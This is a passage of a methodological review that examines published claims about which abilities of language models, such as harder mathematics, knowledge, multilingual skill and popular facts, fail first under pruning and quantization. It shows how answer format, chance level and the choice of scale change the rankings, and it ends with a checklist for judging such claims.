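Some of the audit's reversals involve a change of unit as well as a correction for guessing. In a study of longer prompts by Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Mistral-7B lost 34.2 points on GSM8K and 20.3 on MMLU. Wang and Bagci convert these into corrected losses of 48% and 70%, which reverses the order. These figures imply baselines of about 71% and 54%, so the raw losses are 48% and 38% of the baseline, and subtracting chance causes the reversal on the retention scale. On the logit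 scale, the losses are nearly equal, at about 1.4 and 1.6.

The audit has other limits. Scores that Wang and Bagci read from graphs may be off by one to three points, and a two-point error changes corrected retention by 0.10 if the baseline is 20 points above chance. They read only the pages that reported task comparisons. They list seven studies as having no ranking and one as untestable. That leaves 12 studies for 13 rankings, so one study presumably supplied two. They also have their own theory about which abilities fail first, and they note that the two rankings that held within one format agree with it. Another team should repeat the audit, preferably with the original scores.

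### Is harder mathematics more fragile?

One of those two rankings is from Gromov and colleagues. The other is from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025). *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* reports that quantized reasoning models fail at harder mathematics first. The mathematics tests share a format, so neither guessing nor the need to write an answer explains the order. The study's multiple-choice test was the most damaged of all in three of five settings, so multiple choice doesn't guarantee robustness.

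Lee and colleagues seem to disagree. They applied four quantization methods to 12 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, tested them on 13 datasets, and concluded that the models do not always lose the most accuracy on hard tasks. Their comparison covers many formats, but two of the datasets, GSM8K and the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, require written solutions to mathematics problems.

Their tables include 14 versions of Llama-3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 models quantized to 4 bits. Scores on the harder test fell by more percentage points than GSM8K scores in only five of the 14, but by a larger share of the baseline in 13. The two measures disagree because the baselines are so different. When Llama-3.1-8B was quantized with the AWQ method, GSM8K fell from 76.7% to 73.4% and the harder test from 11.7% to 10.0%. The GSM8K drop was twice as large in percentage points, but it was only 4% of the baseline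 score, compared with 14% for the harder test. On the logit scale, both fell by 0.17.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about units. A score that starts at 12% can't fall by many points, and scores on several of Lee and colleagues' hard tests start even lower. The three Llama-2 models scored below 3% on the hardest mathematics, where a fall would be almost impossible to detect. Harder mathematics usually keeps a smaller share of its score under 4-bit quantization, but whether quantization weakens it more depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the starting score.

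### Knowledge against reasoning in UniComp

Several of these problems affect the knowledge bias that von Rad and colleagues report. They test knowledge by comparing the likelihoods a model assigns to the answer options, but test reasoning mostly by written answers, and they report raw retention. Their knowledge score for Llama-3.1-8B averages five benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, and the easy and hard parts of the science test ARC.

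Readers can use their tables to subtract chance from the scores. The two Minitron models in the table are half-size versions that their developers trained to imitate the original, one with half the layers removed (Depth) and one with narrower layers (Width).

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge, raw retention | Knowledge, corrected | MMLU alone, corrected | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
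| Wanda, 2:4 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Minitron-Depth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Minitron-Width | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The average knowledge score is still higher than the GSM8K score in every row, so guessing doesn't explain the whole gap. But MMLU, the benchmark closest to a test of learned facts, is among those that pruning damages most. Under 2:4 pruning it loses nearly everything, as GSM8K does. PIQA, HellaSwag and the easy half of ARC, which test common sense and simple science, raise the average. It is more accurate to say that pruned Llama models keep the ability to answer easy multiple-choice questions than that they keep their knowledge.

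Pruning Qwen-2.5-7B by 50% with Wanda left corrected retentions of 0.90 on MMLU and 0.87 on GSM8K. Retention was only 0.56 on MATH-500, which has harder problems that also require written solutions. If pruning had weakened reasoning in general, retention on GSM8K should have been lower. The difficulty of the problems seems to matter at least as much as whether they test knowledge or reasoning.

The two Minitron models provide better evidence for a selective loss. Minitron-Depth scores higher than Minitron-Width on MMLU (60.9% against 58.0%) but much lower on GSM8K (30.0% against 51.6%). These differences are about 5 and 12 standard errors, so the two models differ in more than how badly they are damaged. This fits Gromov and colleagues' view that mathematics needs the missing layers.

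Minitron-Depth's MMLU score doesn't show that the missing layers are unimportant for knowledge in general, because Minitron-Width does better on all the other knowledge benchmarks. MMLU may be the exception because Minitron-Depth kept more of the ability to answer by letter. Both models also trained on about 94 billion tokens after the cut, so their scores reflect both what the cut removed and what the training restored.

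Von Rad and colleagues tested more directly whether location matters by pruning only the attention components, only the feed-forward components, or only one half of the layers. Each time they removed 9.62% of all the weights. The models kept 93% to 97% of their knowledge score but only 10% to 21% of their reasoning score. The researchers conclude that the knowledge bias doesn't depend on where the pruning happens.

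Those reasoning scores are hard to believe. Removing half of all the weights with Wanda had left 40%. The reasoning score averages GSM8K, MATH-500 and the four-option test GPQA-Diamond, on which the intact model scored 33.3%. If the average uses the same baselines as the main results, three of the four models scored at most about 12% on GPQA-Diamond, even if they got every mathematics problem wrong. Guessing would give 25%. So most of their outputs probably contained no valid answer, which suggests a problem with the format or the software. We can't tell from this experiment whether location matters for reasoning.

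In another experiment, Von Rad and colleagues replaced ordinary web text with problems from the training sets of GSM8K, MATH and ARC as the calibration text, the sample that a pruning method uses to decide which weights to keep. In Llama pruned with SparseGPT, the GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55.0%, and they infer that web text is a poor match for reasoning. But corrected retention rose by 0.24 on both GSM8K and MMLU, so the new text helped just as much with MMLU's exam questions.

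In Qwen, the new calibration text raised MATH-500 from 43.2% to 59.0% and lowered HellaSwag from 75.4% to 71.1%, changes of about 5 and 7 standard errors. The choice of calibration text therefore does affect which abilities survive in this model. Since the text consisted of problems much like the test questions, it may protect the ability to solve such problems and not reasoning in general.

Von Rad and colleagues also report that compression disproportionately harms multilingual performance. Half of their multilingual and cultural score comes from BBQ, an English test of social bias, so the score is weak evidence. Their results for separate languages are better evidence because they all come from one multiple-choice benchmark, Global-MMLU-Lite. After 50% pruning with Wanda, Llama's corrected retention was 0.75 in English, 0.68 in German, 0.44 in Arabic and 0.35 in Hindi. With about 400 questions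 per language, the gap between English and Hindi is too large to be luck. The claim passes the format check for this model, although the intact model was also best in English, and its English answers may have had wider margins.

### Popular and obscure facts

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu and colleagues tested three models under 11 compression methods and sorted factual questions by the popularity of their subject. Intact models answered far more questions correctly about popular entities than about obscure ones, but compression removed a larger share of the correct answers about popular entities. On the question set PopQA, retention for obscure entities under pruning patterns such as 2:4 was 23 to 40 percentage points above overall retention.

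Wang and Bagci found that rare facts fail first, but they measured rarity by how often the answer appears in training text, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. For capital cities, the capital's frequency predicted survival even among equally common countries, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70. The country's frequency predicted almost nothing once they held the capital's frequency constant. A question about an obscure person's occupation can have a very common answer, such as "politician".

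Popular entities have the higher baseline and the lower retention, so they lose more than obscure ones whether the loss is measured in points, retention or logits. Wu and colleagues' retention measure is more of a concern than the choice of scale. It divides the damaged model's accuracy by the intact model's, so it counts wrong answers that became right. Suppose the intact model gets 15% of the obscure questions and 45% of the popular ones right, and damage happens to correct 3% of its wrong answers in each group. Those corrections raise retention by 17 percentage points for obscure entities but only 4 for popular ones.

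A second measure in the same study avoids this. Wu and colleagues calculated what share of the intact model's correct answers became wrong. Their formula divides by all the questions in a group, but they must have divided by the correct answers, as their text says. Llama answered only 26% of PopQA correctly, so it couldn't have lost 85% to 99% of all the questions, the range they report for the strongest compression. After a light removal of layers, Llama lost 19.1% of its correct answers about obscure entities and 38% to 40% of the others.

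This weakens one of Wang and Bagci's objections, that Wu and colleagues had not restricted the comparison to facts the intact model knew. Their other objection, that some correct answers may be common defaults that damaged models tend to keep giving, still applies. Wu and colleagues also count an answer as correct if it contains the reference wording anywhere, which makes such lucky matches more likely. If damage removed 39% of real knowledge in every group and no default answers, about half of the correct answers about obscure entities would have to be defaults to produce a loss of 19.1%. That is a large share, but nobody has measured the actual one.

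The result also depends on the question set, since losses on a second set, Head-to-Tail, were generally higher and their order less consistent. Wu and colleagues have good evidence that compressed models lose a larger share of their correct PopQA answers about popular entities than about less popular ones, but they haven't shown that well-known facts are more fragile. To test that, someone would need to classify the same questions by both entity popularity and answer frequency, and remove those that a default answer gets right.

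### When the site of damage matters

Wang and Bagci found their order of failure mainly by spreading damage throughout the model, so it is weaker evidence against studies that damage chosen parts. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, the symptoms depended on which components the researchers damaged, and removing late layers seemed to disturb the order that Wang and Bagci usually found. Gromov and colleagues also removed particular layers, so a shared order under random damage doesn't refute their results.

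### Questions to ask of a published ranking

- Do the tests of the two abilities use the same answer format, and does the order hold in a second format?
- What would a wrecked model score on each test, and how far above that was the intact model?
- Do the questions differ in difficulty, and do the authors report answer margins or several levels of difficulty?
- How many of the damaged model's written answers were invalid or in the wrong format?
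- Does the order stay the same in percentage points, corrected retention and logits?
- Is the difference between the two losses larger than its own standard error, and does it recur with other random seeds or calibration samples?
- Did the retraining or calibration text resemble one of the tests more than the other?
- Does any other kind of damage produce the opposite order?
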